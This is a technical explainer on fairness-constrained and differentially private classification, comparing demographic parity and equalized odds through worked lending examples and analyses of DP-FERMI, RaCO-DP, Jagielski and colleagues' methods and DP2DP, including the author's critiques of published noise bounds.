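The two sets of formulas differ because the criteria weight approvals differently. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) writes each criterion as a weight on every approval. Demographic parity gives all approvals within a group the same weight. Equal opportunity weights each approval by the applicant's probability of repaying, so approving someone with a 20% chance of repaying raises the group's TPR a quarter as much as approving someone with an 80%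 chance.

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) extends the threshold result to partial fairness. It proves that, for a broad class of fairness scores including the demographic parity gap, the best trade-offs all use a fixed threshold in each group. This holds whether the developer changes the data, the training or the finished model's decisions. A flexible model trained with a demographic parity regulariser should therefore move towards such thresholds, even though nobody sets them explicitly.

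For demographic parity, the best rule always approves people above a threshold. Wilms and Heitz show that if the fairness score instead measures how much people benefit from decisions, for example by counting a loan that ends in default as a harm, the best trade-off can be to approve people below a threshold in one group. The lender then favors the least promising applicants in that group.

Leaving the group out of the model's inputs does not necessarily prevent different thresholds. Wilms and Heitz give an example in which a trained model reconstructs the group from other features. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) derives the best rule for models that cannot see the group. The rule gives each applicant a threshold that depends on how likely that person is to belong to each group. Two applicants who are equally likely to repay can get different decisions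 because one has a postcode that is common in group 1.

### The best classifier under equalized odds

Equalized odds requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to match across groups, and one threshold per group is often not enough to achieve this. As a lender lowers its threshold for a group, both rates rise, and the pairs of values form the group's ROC curve. The lender must reach the same pair in every group, but two groups' curves may meet only at the useless extremes where the lender approves nobody or everybody.

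Hardt and colleagues solve this by allowing some random decisions, which let the lender reach points below a group's curve. Suppose a single threshold in group 1 gives a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 20%. The lender predicts better in group 0 and has these options there:

| Threshold in group 0 | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 0% |
| Medium | 90% | 10% |
| Lenient | 100% | 40% |

None of them matches group 1. But the lender can approve everyone above the strict threshold, reject everyone below the lenient one and flip a coin for each person in between. This approves 40% of repayers for certain and half of the other 60%, so the TPR is 70%. The 40% of defaulters who fall between the thresholds get loans half the time, so the FPR is 20%. Both rates then match group 1's.

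If group 0 has 500 repayers and 500 defaulters, the medium threshold produces 100 errors and the coin-flipping rule produces 250. The extra 150 errors don't benefit anyone in group 1. They occur because the lender doesn't have the information to make its predictions for group 1 as accurate as those the medium threshold gives for group 0.

The reachable pairs lie under every group's curve, so the worst-predicted group limits the result. The random decisions do not contradict the theorem by Wilms and Heitz, which covers fairness scores built from a single rate per group, such as TPR, but not criteria that require two rates to match.

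*Attainability and Optimality* (2022) calls correcting a finished model in this way suboptimal because the result performs no better, and often worse, than the model does on the weakest group. But Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the exact probability of repayment given all the features and the group, no classifier using the same information can satisfy equalized odds with a lower expected loss than the corrected model. The objection therefore applies to imperfect scores and to models that output only yes or no, where including the criterion in training may produce a better classifier.

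### Drift towards the majority group

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates but does not specify what the common rate should be. Minimizing the loss determines that rate, and because the loss weights every applicant equally, the larger group has more influence on it.

Suppose a lender can predict every repayment among its 800 applicants in group 0, of whom 60% repay, and its 200 in group 1, of whom 40% repay. If it approves the same share of both groups, the number of errors depends on that share:

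| Common selection rate | Errors in group 0 | Errors in group 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (group 0's base rate) | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 56% (overall base rate) | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| 50% (midpoint) | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 40% (group 1's base rate) | 160 | 0 | 160 |

The best choice is the majority's base rate, which puts every error on the minority. Here the lender approves 40 defaulters in group 1. If the base rates were swapped, it would instead reject 40 repayers in group 1.

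Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, prove that the most accurate model satisfying exact demographic parity selects every group at the majority group's base rate, provided that one group makes up more than half of the data and the features determine the outcome.

They also give a bound for models that only approximately satisfy demographic parity. If the majority makes up a share 1/2 + d of the data, every group's selection rate lies within (1/2 + 1/(4d)) × v of the majority's base rate, where v is twice the demographic parity gap if there are two groups and decisions are yes-or-no. For a gap of 5 points and a majority of 80%, the bound is about 13 points. For the same gap and a majority of 51%, it exceeds 100 points and so doesn't restrict the selection rates. The corresponding theorem for ERMI bounds only the average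 distance across people, so it guarantees less about a small group.

Real outcomes are rarely fully predictable. Lei and colleagues relax the assumption that they are, but their replacement condition is also strict, and they could not check whether their datasets meet it. The threshold formulas suggest a milder version of the same effect. With 800 majority and 200 minority applicants, the majority's threshold moved by 5 points and the minority's by 20. The majority's selection rate will therefore often change less, though this also depends on how many applicants are close to each threshold.

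Their experiments fit this pattern. They sampled the COMPAS and Adult datasets so that one group made up 80% of the data, then trained logistic regressions with and without a regulariser based on Rényi correlation. According to Lowy and colleagues, this regulariser has the same objective as ERMI when there are two groups and yes-or-no outcomes. The last row for each dataset adds a remedy that Lei and colleagues propose.

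| | Positive predictions, majority | Positive predictions, minority | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no regulariser | 53.0% | 25.5% | 67.5% |
| COMPAS, regulariser | 51.9% | 49.8% | 66.4% |
| COMPAS, regulariser and remedy | 40.7% | 39.0% | 65.4% |
| Adult, no regulariser | 32.5% | 11.9% | 82.0% |
| Adult, regulariser | 32.1% | 30.2% | 80.6% |
| Adult, regulariser and remedy | 23.8% | 21.7% | 80.1% |

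On COMPAS, a positive prediction means that the model predicts the person will reoffend. The regulariser closed most of the gap by almost doubling the share of white defendants predicted to reoffend. White defendants were the minority in this sample, and the rate for everyone else barely changed. On Adult, the model predicted a high income for far more women than before and for about as many men.

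An experiment on CelebA had a more extreme result. The model predicted gender on a sample in which 80% of the people had blond hair. With a demographic parity regulariser, the share of non-blond people it labelled as women rose from 57.3% to 98.8%, so it mislabelled nearly every man without blond hair.

The remedy, called SA-DRO, trains the model against the least favourable mix of groups within a set distance of the real mix, which reduces the majority's influence. In the table, it moved both groups close to the midpoint of their original rates and reduced accuracy by at most a further percentage point. The midpoint is not necessarily fairer than the majority's rate, so a developer who chooses demographic parity should decide what common rate would be acceptable and check the rate the trained model reaches.

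Drift can also hurt organisations that train a model together. Lei and colleagues split Adult among four simulated participants, one with mostly women and three with mostly men. With a demographic parity regulariser, the first participant got 74.8% accuracy from joint training and 79.0% from training on its own data alone. With SA-DRO, joint training reached 79.3%, so the participant no longer had an accuracy incentive to train alone.

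Lei and colleagues state that their findings do not apply to equalized odds. If a lender can predict every repayment, each group can keep its own selection rate under that criterion, so training need not pull the minority's rate towards the majority's. When prediction is imperfect, the larger group still has more influence over the TPR and FPR that the groups share. The best pair of rates depends on the overall base rate. For the lender with 800 applicants in group 0 and 200 in group 1, this is 56%, much closer to group 0's 60% than to group 1's 40%.

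## Adding privacy noise to fairness-constrained training

A fairness regulariser uses each applicant's group at every training step, so the trained model can reveal which group an applicant belongs to. Private methods prevent this by adding noise to the fairness calculation. Equalized odds usually needs more noise than demographic parity because it also divides each group by true outcome, which leaves fewer people in each calculation.

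### How DP-FERMI works

DP-FERMI is the private algorithm that Lowy and colleagues introduced in *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning*. It uses the ERMI regulariser from the previous section and keeps the extra numbers w, one for each pair of decision and group, in a matrix W. It looks for the model that minimises, and the W that maximises,

loss + λ × average of ψ over all applicants.

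For an applicant in group r,

ψ = Σⱼ qⱼ × (2 w(j, r) / √p(r) − Σₛ w(j, s)²) − 1.

Here qⱼ is the model's predicted probability of decision j, p(r) is group r's share of the data, and s runs over all groups. For a fixed model, the largest possible average of ψ equals ERMI. Adjusting W to maximize this average therefore measures the dependence between decisions and groups, and adjusting the model reduces that dependence.

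The best value of w(j, r) is group r's share of the people who receive decision j, divided by √p(r). If the two groups are equally large and decisions don't depend on group, all four entries are 0.71. For classifier 1, which approves 45% of group 0 and 24% of group 1, the approval entries are 0.92 for group 0 and 0.49 for group 1. These values make the regulariser push the model to approve fewer people in group 0 and more in group 1.

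Training proceeds as follows:

1. The program computes each group's share p(r) and sets every entry of W to zero.
2. It draws a random batch of m applicants.
3. It computes the average gradient of the objective with respect to the model's parameters, adds Gaussian noise to the regulariser's part, and moves the parameters to lower the objective.
4. It computes the average gradient with respect to W, adds separate Gaussian noise, and moves W to raise the objective. If W becomes too large, the program pulls it back within a fixed limit.
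5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has taken T steps.

The loss gradient needs no noise under attribute-only privacy because it does not depend on anyone's group. The noise in both updates must scale with λ because a larger λ increases each person's influence.

### How much noise demographic parity needs

If one applicant's group changes from 0 to 1, their contribution to the gradient for W disappears from the entries for group 0 and appears in the entries for group 1. The contribution to each entry is 2qⱼ/√p(r), so a person contributes more in a smaller group.

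For example, a lender might have 800 applicants in group 0 and 200 in group 1. If the model approves an applicant with a probability of 70%, the squared change is 4 × (0.7² + 0.3²) × (1/0.8 + 1/0.2) / m² = 14.5/m². The division by m² is there because the program averages over the batch. The squared change is largest, at 25/m², when the probability of approval is 0% or 100%.

Lowy and colleagues use a simpler upper bound. Let ρ now stand for the smallest group's share of the data. The squared sensitivity is then at most

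8 / (m² ρ),

which is 40/m² for this lender. With two groups, the exact maximum is 4/(m² ρ(1 − ρ)), so the simpler bound is nearly twice as large as necessary when one group is very small.

The resulting noise on each entry of W has variance

σ² = 16 T ln(1/δ) / (ε² n² ρ),

where n is the number of records. The batch size cancels out. A larger batch dilutes each person's contribution, but it is also more likely to include that person. The noise on the model's parameters has a variance L²D² times as large, where L limits how fast the predicted probabilities can change and D limits the entries of W.

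In the Adult experiments, training ran for 200 passes over about 36,600 records in batches of 1,024, or roughly 7,150 steps. With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and women making up a third of the records, the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.054 per entry. The learning rate was at most 0.01, so one step's noise moves an entry by about 0.0005.

The guarantee covers only datasets in which every group's share is at least ρ. A developer therefore needs a safe lower limit for ρ, perhaps from public statistics.

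The proof appears to have two gaps. First, the program uses the exact shares p(r), which change slightly when one person changes group. This alters the contributions of everyone else in both groups, even at steps when the batch does not include that person, but the proof includes only the person's own contribution. The developer can fix this by computing noisy group counts once and using them throughout. If this step uses ε = 0.1, the noise in each count would have a standard deviation of about 28 people, which hardly matters for a group as large as Adult's 16,192 women.

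Second, the proof sets the noise for the W updates and the model updates as if each could use the full privacy budget. Added together, they could use 2ε and 2δ. A developer should run one privacy accountant over both.

### Deriving the noise for equalized odds

For equalized odds, Lowy and colleagues split the regulariser into one part for each true outcome (label) and give each part its own W. The lender would have one W for repayers and another for defaulters. Lowy and colleagues prove the noise level only for demographic parity. The rest of this subsection adapts that proof to equalized odds, so it is a derivation, not a published theorem.

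In each part, the group's share of everyone, p(r), becomes its share among people with the same true outcome, p(r | y). An applicant who repays contributes only to the repayers' W. Under attribute-only privacy, the applicant's group can change but the true outcome cannot, so the defaulters' W stays the same. The squared sensitivity for outcome y is therefore at most

8 / (m² ρ_y),

where ρ_y is the smallest group's share among people with outcome y. The noise formula keeps its form, with ρ_y in place of ρ.

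A group's overall share is a weighted average of its shares among people with each outcome. At least one of those shares is therefore no larger than the overall share, so the smallest ρ_y cannot exceed ρ. Under this bound, equalized odds needs at least as much noise on the model's parameters as demographic parity when L and D are the same.

Each W also learns from fewer people. If a quarter of applicants have outcome y, only about a quarter of each batch contributes to the W for y, but the program still divides by the full batch size. This shrinks the useful part of the gradient to a quarter without reducing the noise. The developer could quadruple the learning rate to make this W learn as fast as the others, but that would also quadruple the noise.

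The full Adult dataset has 48,842 records. Women make up 33.2% of them, but only 15.1% of the people with high incomes (1,769 of 11,687). The table shows the noise in each W as a multiple of the noise in the demographic parity version.

| | People who contribute | Women's share | Noise | Noise relative to useful gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 48,842 | 33.2% | 1 | 1 |
| Equalized odds, high incomes | 11,687 | 15.1% | 1.48 | 6.2 |
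| Equalized odds, low incomes | 37,155 | 38.8% | 0.92 | 1.2 |

The figure of 1.48 is the square root of 33.2/15.1. Dividing it by 0.239, the share of people with high incomes, gives 6.2. With the exact sensitivity for two groups, these figures fall to 1.31 and 5.5.

The noise depends on women's share of high earners, so ρ is that share, not the 3.6% of the data that high-earning women make up. The size of the high-income group affects only how much useful information reaches that W.

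The model has only one set of parameters, so its noise must be large enough for the worse of the two outcomes. For the same limit D, the noise is 1.48 times as large as under demographic parity. D may also need to be higher, because an entry of W can be as large as 1/√ρ_y.

With the same number of steps, matching the noise level under demographic parity would require either 6.2 times as many high-income W records or ε = 6.2 instead of ε = 1. The final equalized odds gap will not necessarily be 6.2 times as large, because noise partly averages out over thousands of steps and the gap also depends on how well the model predicts income in each group.

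Unlabelled data can also reduce the noise for demographic parity. Say and colleagues point out that developers can enforce demographic parity with such data because its definition does not involve true outcomes. A lender with 10,000 completed loans and 90,000 recent applications could calculate the demographic parity regulariser on all 100,000 people, which would cut the noise on W to a tenth for the same number of steps. An equalized odds regulariser could use only the completed loans because it requires true outcomes.

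### What changes under full-record privacy

Under full-record privacy, an applicant's features and true outcome can change along with the group. Lowy and colleagues raise the variance of the noise on W to

32 T ln(1/δ) / (ε² n²) × (1/ρ + D²).

With Adult's figures and D = 1, the standard deviation is 1.63 times as large as under attribute-only privacy. For equalized odds, changing one person's outcome moves that person from one W matrix to another, so both matrices change. Adding the two changes gives the same formula, with the smallest ρ_y in place of ρ. On Adult, equalized odds needs 1.38 times as much noise on W as demographic parity, instead of 1.48, because the D² term does not depend on group size.

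The larger change concerns the loss, whose gradient depends on income, debts and repayment. Full-record privacy must protect all three, but the noise level that Lowy and colleagues state for this case covers only the regulariser. At λ = 0, their algorithm would add no noise, making it ordinary, non-private training.

Their more general theorem avoids this problem by basing the noise on the length of each person's whole gradient, including the loss. A developer can limit that length by clipping, as in DP-SGD. The noise on the model's parameters then no longer depends directly on ρ, but small groups lose more information because clipping shortens long gradients most, and the regulariser tends to lengthen these groups' gradients by dividing by √p(r) or √p(r | y). On Adult, that division multiplies a woman's term by 1.7 under demographic parity and, if she has a high income, by 2.6 under equalized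 odds.

### Experiments with DP-FERMI

Lowy and colleagues tested the demographic parity version with logistic regression on four datasets, with gender as the group in each:

- Adult, with about 48,000 records, and Retired Adult, with about 45,000, for predicting a high income;
- Credit Card, with about 30,000 records from Taiwan, for predicting a missed payment;
- Parkinsons, with about 5,800 records, for predicting whether a patient's symptom score is above the median.

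They used ε = 0.5, 1, 3 and 9, and averaged 15 training runs at each level. They tested equalized odds at ε = 0.5, 1 and 3 on Adult and Credit Card, and gave initial results for Retired Adult. They varied λ to trace the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. They also tuned the clipping threshold and the limit on W, but did not report including the privacy loss from this tuning in ε.

The comparisons of DP-FERMI with other methods for demographic parity and equalized odds both included the method from Tran, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck's *Differentially Private and Fair Deep Learning* (2020). The equalized odds comparison added a method from Jagielski and colleagues. DP-FERMI had the best trade-off at every privacy level in both comparisons.

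At a fixed accuracy, DP-FERMI improved the demographic parity gap over the method from Tran and colleagues by a median of 65.89% and an average of 79.65%. For equalized odds, the median improvement was 90.02% and the average was 96.65%.

These percentages measure improvement over other methods, so they are not evidence that equalized odds is easier to achieve privately. The other methods may have been worse at equalized odds to begin with. For example, if a competing method had a demographic parity gap of 6 points and an equalized odds gap of 30, improvements of 66% and 90% would leave gaps of about 2 and 3 points. The equalized odds gap would still be larger, even though it improved more.

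The two sets of experiments also used different datasets, competing methods and privacy levels. A better comparison would train both versions on the same data with the same ε, then report each fairness gap before and after adding noise. Readers cannot make that comparison from the medians because the charts show trade-off curves without the exact gaps.

In a larger experiment, Lowy and colleagues used more than 20,000 face images from the UTK-Face dataset. They trained a neural network with 1.6 million parameters to predict which of nine age ranges a person belonged to, and applied the demographic parity regulariser across five ethnic groups. They used batches of 64 and privacy budgets from ε = 10 to 100. DP-FERMI trained stably, whereas the competing methods mostly predicted the same age range for everyone.

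Even ε = 10 is a weak guarantee, since changing one person's group can make an outcome about 22,000 times as likely. Lowy and colleagues chose large values because privacy noise does more harm in large models. They prove that DP-FERMI approaches a point where the objective is nearly flat, but their upper bound on the expected squared slope there grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Going from about 100 parameters to 1.6 million multiplies that bound by about 125. The full theorem also has an error term inversely proportional to batch size, so the guarantee is weaker for small batches.

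They did not test equalized odds on UTK-Face. Doing so would have divided the images into 45 cells averaging about 440 images each, with far fewer in the rarest combinations of age and ethnicity.

### A weight for each fairness constraint

In DP-FERMI, the developer chooses a single λ. Tran and colleagues instead treat fairness as a list of constraints and learn a weight for each one during training. For demographic parity, every group's average prediction must equal the average for all applicants, which gives one constraint per group. Equalized odds requires the same equality separately among repayers and among defaulters, which gives two constraints per group.

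The training objective is the loss plus each constraint's violation multiplied by its weight. After every pass through the data, the program raises each weight in proportion to its constraint's violation, up to a fixed maximum, so a constraint that the model keeps violating counts for more in the objective. This is called a Lagrangian method, after the standard technique for turning constraints into weighted penalties.

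Tran and colleagues protect only group membership and add noise in two places. For the model update, they bound the sensitivity by

2 C λ_max / (k − 1),

where C is the clipping threshold, λ_max is the largest allowed weight and k is the number of people in the smallest group or cell in the batch. For the weight update, the bound is √2 C′ / (K − 1), where C′ is a second clipping threshold and K is the corresponding number in the whole dataset.

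The sensitivity increases because the cells are smaller. Doubling the number of constraints does not by itself double it, since moving one person to another group still affects only two constraints. On the full Adult dataset, K falls from 16,192 (all women) to 1,769 (women with high incomes), so the noise in the weight update becomes 9.2 times as large. The comparable factor for DP-FERMI is 6.2.

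Small batches can also leave the formula for the model update without a usable noise level. A random batch of 100 people from Adult contains 3.6 women with high incomes on average, but about 12% of such batches contain one or none, which is too few for the formula. Another problem is that the noise level depends on the private group counts. A developer could avoid both problems by drawing a fixed number of people from each cell.

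The proof's bound on how much one person can change the model update can also be too low by almost half. Suppose 99 people in a group have gradients of length C in one direction, and one more person has a gradient of the same length in the opposite direction. Removing that last person changes the group's average gradient by 2C/100, but the proof's bound is only C/99.

Tran and colleagues tested both criteria at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, so their results allow a more direct comparison than the DP-FERMI percentages. They used neural networks on Income (a version of Adult), COMPAS and Bank, which records whether bank customers opened a savings deposit. On Bank, they compared two, three or five age groups.

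Each entry below gives the gap for an ordinary model, their private and fair model, and a non-private fair model, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 18.1 / 1.9 / 4.4 | 9.4 / 4.4 / 4.2 |
| COMPAS | 12.1 / 9.8 / 4.8 | 11.8 / 11.5 / 9.7 |
| Bank, two age groups | 29.9 / 12.6 / 3.0 | 23.9 / 18.8 / 12.5 |
| Bank, three age groups | 31.7 / 21.8 / 6.7 | 24.4 / 27.9 / 19.9 |
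| Bank, five age groups | 34.1 / 19.3 / 9.1 | 27.1 / 29.7 / 21.4 |

The private method reduced the demographic parity gap on all five tasks. It reduced the equalized odds gap on three, though only slightly on COMPAS, and increased it on the other two. This fits the prediction that noise harms equalized odds more than demographic parity, especially when there are many small cells.

Privacy is probably not the whole explanation, though. The non-private method also reduced the equalized odds gap by only 18% to 55%, compared with 60% to 90% for the demographic parity gap. Most of the equalized odds results varied considerably between the five test splits, with standard deviations of about 8 points on the Bank tasks.

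Accuracy was higher under equalized odds than under demographic parity. On Income, it fell from 84.8% to 79.9% under demographic parity, but only to 84.1% under equalized odds. The ordinary model already had a fairly small equalized odds gap on this dataset, so training had less to correct.

Tran and colleagues found that adding less noise (a larger ε) sometimes lowered accuracy slightly, because the model could follow the fairness constraints more closely.

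They also extended the method to datasets in which some people decline to state their group. If only a fraction f of people answer, the sensitivity grows by a factor of 1/f, so the noise is 2.5 times as large when 60% do not answer. This formula contradicts the paper's claim that missing answers reduce the necessary noise. The increase could be even larger for equalized odds if people in the smallest cell are less likely to answer.

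### Comparing whole score distributions

ERMI compares only average predicted probabilities. It therefore misses the difference between the groups in the previous section's example, where everyone in group 0 has a predicted probability of 55%, while half of group 1 has 90% and the other half 20%.

*Learning with Differentially Private (Sliced) Wasserstein Gradients* (Rodríguez-Vítores, Lalanne and Loubes, 2025) uses a regulariser that detects this difference, the squared Wasserstein distance between the two groups' scores. It pairs the scores in order, from lowest to highest, and averages the squared differences. In the example, every pair differs by 0.35, so the squared distance is 0.1225. It is zero only if the two groups have identical score distributions, which gives them equal selection rates at any cut-off.

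For demographic parity, the method compares the two groups' score distributions. For equalized odds, it makes the comparison separately for each true outcome and averages the results. If the scores lie between −M and M, and the gradient of each score has a length of at most G, the regulariser's gradient has a sensitivity of at most

demographic parity: 16MG / (size of the smallest group),

equalized odds: 16MG / (R × size of the smallest cell),

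where R is the number of possible outcomes. The published result also includes the loss, whose sensitivity depends only on the total number of records.

This theorem confirms the general pattern in the DP-FERMI derivation, although the dependence on group size differs. On Adult, the equalized odds bound is 4.6 times the demographic parity bound. Averaging over two outcomes also halves the useful gradient from each comparison, so the noise is 9.2 times as large relative to that gradient.

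Rodríguez-Vítores and colleagues assume fixed group sizes and, for equalized odds, fixed cell sizes. Their neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one person with another from the same group or cell, so their privacy guarantee differs from both attribute-only and full-record privacy. It does not directly cover a change in someone's group, which is what attribute-only privacy protects, so a lender that needs to hide applicants' race could not rely on it.

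The experiment tested classifiers for both criteria on 30,000 simulated records. A stronger regulariser brought the groups' scores closer together, and training at ε = 1 gave nearly the same results as training without privacy. But the two groups were equally large, and even the smallest cells had about 4,500 records, or 15% of the data, whereas women with high incomes make up 3.6% of the Adult dataset. The experiment included no competing methods or real datasets, so it does not show how well the method handles a rare cell.

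### Setting the permitted gap directly

Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025), in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, introduced RaCO-DP, which provides full-record privacy and lets the developer specify the largest permitted gap. With DP-FERMI, a developer who wants a gap below 5 points has to try several values of λ, and each attempt uses some of the privacy budget.

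At each step, RaCO-DP sums the predicted probabilities for each decision within each group in the batch and adds Laplace noise to the resulting small table of totals. Each person belongs to one group and has probabilities that add up to 1, so adding or removing someone changes the table by at most 1 in total. RaCO-DP then uses the noisy table to check the constraints, adjust their weights and calculate each person's gradient, and only the gradients need further noise.

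For equalized odds, the natural version of this table has a row for each combination of group and true label, instead of one for each group. Each person still belongs to only one row, so the noise in each entry stays the same, but it matters more in rows that cover few people. A batch of 1,000 people from the Adult dataset includes about 332 women, of whom 36 have high incomes. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 people changes the estimated selection rate for women by about 1.5 percentage points and their estimated true positive rate by about 14 percentage points.

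Yaghini and colleagues report better trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and privacy than DP-FERMI achieves on four standard datasets. They also trained a deep network on CelebA and handled 18 demographic parity constraints at once on ACS Employment.

For demographic parity, RaCO-DP limits the gap between each group and everyone outside it, so when there are more than two groups, two of them can differ by more than the limit. For example, with three equally large groups and a limit of 6 points, two of the groups could differ by 8 points. The paper's introduction describes similar rates of positive outcomes across genders as equalized odds, but its formal definition correctly calls this demographic parity.

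## Correcting a private model's decisions after training

A developer can also adjust a trained model's decisions to meet the chosen criterion. This requires far fewer differentially private statistics than fairness-constrained training does. With two groups, a correction for equalized odds needs eight counts, and a correction for demographic parity needs the groups' shares and one fitted adjustment. The eight counts must come from people whose true outcomes are known, while the demographic parity correction can also use data from people without recorded outcomes.

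### Eight noisy counts for equalized odds

Jagielski and colleagues made a private version of the correction by Hardt and colleagues. It starts from a classifier trained on features and true outcomes but not on groups, so under attribute-only privacy this classifier needs no noise. The correction then has four steps:

1. The program counts the people in each combination of decision, group and true outcome, and divides each count by m, the total number of people.
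2. It adds Laplace noise with scale 2/(mε) to each of these shares.
3. It solves a linear program, which finds the most accurate correction that keeps the gaps in TPR and FPR below a limit γ.
4. The lender applies the solution to each new applicant.

The noise has this scale because the counts, like the cell counts in the first section, have a sensitivity of 2 under attribute-only privacy. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.8 people per count, regardless of the dataset's size.

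The linear program has two unknowns per group: the probability p₁ of approving someone whom the classifier approved, and the probability p₀ of approving someone whom it rejected. A group's corrected TPR is then

TPR × p₁ + (1 − TPR) × p₀,

and the same formula gives the corrected FPR.

The lender from the first section has 800 applicants in group 0 and 200 in group 1. Without noise, and with γ = 0, the solution is:

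| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approves, if the classifier approved (p₁) | 89.2% | 100% |
| Approves, if the classifier rejected (p₀) | 0% | 3.3% |
| TPR before and after | 85% → 75.8% | 75% → 75.8% |
| FPR before and after | 20% → 17.8% | 15% → 17.8% |

The correction mostly takes loans away. It randomly rejects about 51 people in group 0 whom the classifier had approved, 44 of whom would have repaid. In group 1, about four more people get a loan. Errors rise from 174 to 214.

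With noise, the program solves the same problem for slightly wrong counts. Suppose the noise turns the 60 approved repayers in group 1 into 63 and the 20 rejected repayers into 18, and leaves the other six counts unchanged. The solution then has no gap on the noisy counts, but on the real applicants the TPR is 78.7% in group 0 and 76.0% in group 1, a gap of 2.7 points.

### The fairness bound

Jagielski and colleagues prove a limit on this leftover gap. Let L = ln(4k/β), where k is the number of groups and β is the allowed probability of failure. With probability at least 1 − β, the gap in TPR between group 0 and another group is at most

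γ + 8L / (nε − 4L),

where n is the number of repayers in the smaller of those two groups. The limit for FPR is the same, with defaulters in place of repayers. The theorem requires every cell to have more than 4L/ε people, which is about 20 people with two groups, β = 0.05 and ε = 1.

The table is for 10,000 people, of whom 2,000 are in group 1. It shows how much the bound adds to γ if repayers in group 1 are the smallest cell. The last column uses the group's size in the formula instead of the cell's, to show roughly what demographic parity would require.

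| Repayers in group 1 | Share of all the data | Extra gap, equalized odds | Extra gap, using the group's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 8.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 1% | 51 points | 2.1 points |

The last column is only an illustration, because Jagielski and colleagues prove the bound only for equalized odds, though they write that their techniques also apply to demographic parity. If the program reused the eight noisy counts and summed them over the true outcomes, the worst-case noise would double and 2.1 points would become 4.1. That is still well below 8.5, and it would not change if fewer members of group 1 repaid.

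The extra gap shrinks quickly with more data, falling from 51 percentage points to 4.1 with 100,000 people and the smallest cell still at 1%. The accuracy guarantee does not depend on the size of the smallest cell. In the example with 10,000 people, the private correction's error rate is at most 2.4 percentage points higher than that of the non-private one.

The bound is much larger than the typical error. In a cell of 100 repayers with a TPR of 80%, noise at ε = 1 typically moves the estimated TPR by about 2.3 points, compared with the bound's 51. Half of the bound comes from loosening the linear program's limit so that the best non-private correction is still allowed. A developer could instead keep the limit at γ. A solution would always exist, since approving everyone gives equal rates, but the accuracy guarantee would no longer apply.

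The bound also covers only the people in the dataset. Even without privacy, a TPR estimated from 100 repayers has a sampling error of about 4 points, so for a cell this small, sampling error matters more than the privacy noise.

### A game between a learner and an auditor

Correcting decisions after training does not generally give the most accurate fair classifier, and it requires knowing each new applicant's group. Jagielski and colleagues therefore also built fairness into training, as a repeated game. In each round, a learner picks the classifier with the lowest sum of loss and weighted fairness violations, and an auditor raises the weights on the constraints that the classifier violates most. The final model chooses at random among the classifiers from all the rounds.

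Both the auditor and the learner need noise. The auditor sees fairness violations with Laplace noise added. The learner uses the exponential mechanism, which picks a classifier at random, with lower-loss classifiers exponentially more likely to be chosen. Running this mechanism can take impractically long, so Jagielski and colleagues replaced it with a noisy regression in their experiment.

A parameter B caps the total weight the auditor can use. The final model's gap exceeds γ by at most (1 + 2ν)/B, and its error rate exceeds that of the best fair classifier by at most 2ν. The term ν grows in proportion to B, and shrinks as the smallest cell's share or the square root of mε grows. Raising B from 10 to 20 cuts the 1/B term in the gap bound from 10 percentage points to 5, but doubles the possible loss of accuracy. Without privacy, more rounds would bring the error back down and only add computing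 time, but with privacy they also mean more noise in each round.

For the 1/B part of the gap to vanish, the developer must settle for equal false positive rates instead of equalized odds, and the classifiers must be free to use group membership, even to approve everyone in one group and nobody else. B can then equal the number of groups.

The problem is harder for classifiers that cannot use group membership, because one person can have a large effect on which of them count as fair. Suppose the limit on the FPR gap is 1 point and a lender has one useful classifier, with a gap of exactly 1 point. If one defaulter moves to the other group, the gap becomes 1.1 points. A lender that cannot use group membership may now apply the classifier only 91% of the time and must reject everyone otherwise, so it loses 9% of the benefit. A lender that can use it can instead approve everyone in the disadvantaged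 group 0.1% of the time, which brings the gap back to the limit with almost no loss of benefit. For a small example of this kind, Jagielski and colleagues prove that the best achievable error rate has a sensitivity of order 1/(γm) for group-blind classifiers and 1/m for classifiers that use the group. A private estimate of that error rate therefore needs more noise when the classifier is group-blind.

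Jagielski and colleagues compared the two algorithms on Communities and Crime, a dataset of about 2,000 US communities in which the task is to predict a high rate of violent crime. The correction after training achieved good trade-offs between accuracy and equalized odds at meaningful levels of ε. The game needed values of ε that they call unreasonable and that Lowy and colleagues put above 100. Jagielski and colleagues calculate that ten times as much data would give the game the same trade-off at a tenth of the ε. The calculation is based on ten hypothetical copies of each record, so it shows how the method scales and is not a result on a larger dataset. They expect the game to perform better than the correction once a dataset is large enough, because only the game is designed to approach the performance of the best fair classifier.

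### DP2DP: group thresholds from unlabelled data

For demographic parity, Say and colleagues proposed a correction called DP2DP, which works in two phases on two separate sets of people.

In phase 1, the developer trains a model on data from people with known outcomes to estimate each applicant's probability of repaying. The developer can use DP-SGD, or train normally and add noise afterwards. In the second case, adding noise once to the parameters is safer than adding it to every prediction, because each new prediction would use up more of the privacy budget.

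Phase 2 uses people whose features and groups are known but whose outcomes are not. The program computes each group's share of these people and adds Gaussian noise. It then fits multipliers, which are weights that raise or lower each group's scores. With two groups and yes-or-no decisions, the multipliers affect decisions only through one number, c. The rule uses the best thresholds under demographic parity from the section on training objectives, with c in place of t and the noisy shares in place of the exact ones. Raising c raises the threshold for group 0 and lowers it for group 1.

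To find c, the program repeatedly draws a small batch, choosing a group at random and then a person from that group. It raises c if the model approves too many people in group 0 compared with group 1, and lowers c if the model approves too few. It adds Gaussian noise to each update. The program also replaces the sharp cut-off with a very steep smooth curve, because gradient methods need a function without jumps.

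Errors in the shares do little harm to fairness. The program fits c after adding noise to the shares, so c can compensate for the errors. A wrong share only changes how the adjustment is divided between the two thresholds, which may reduce accuracy somewhat.

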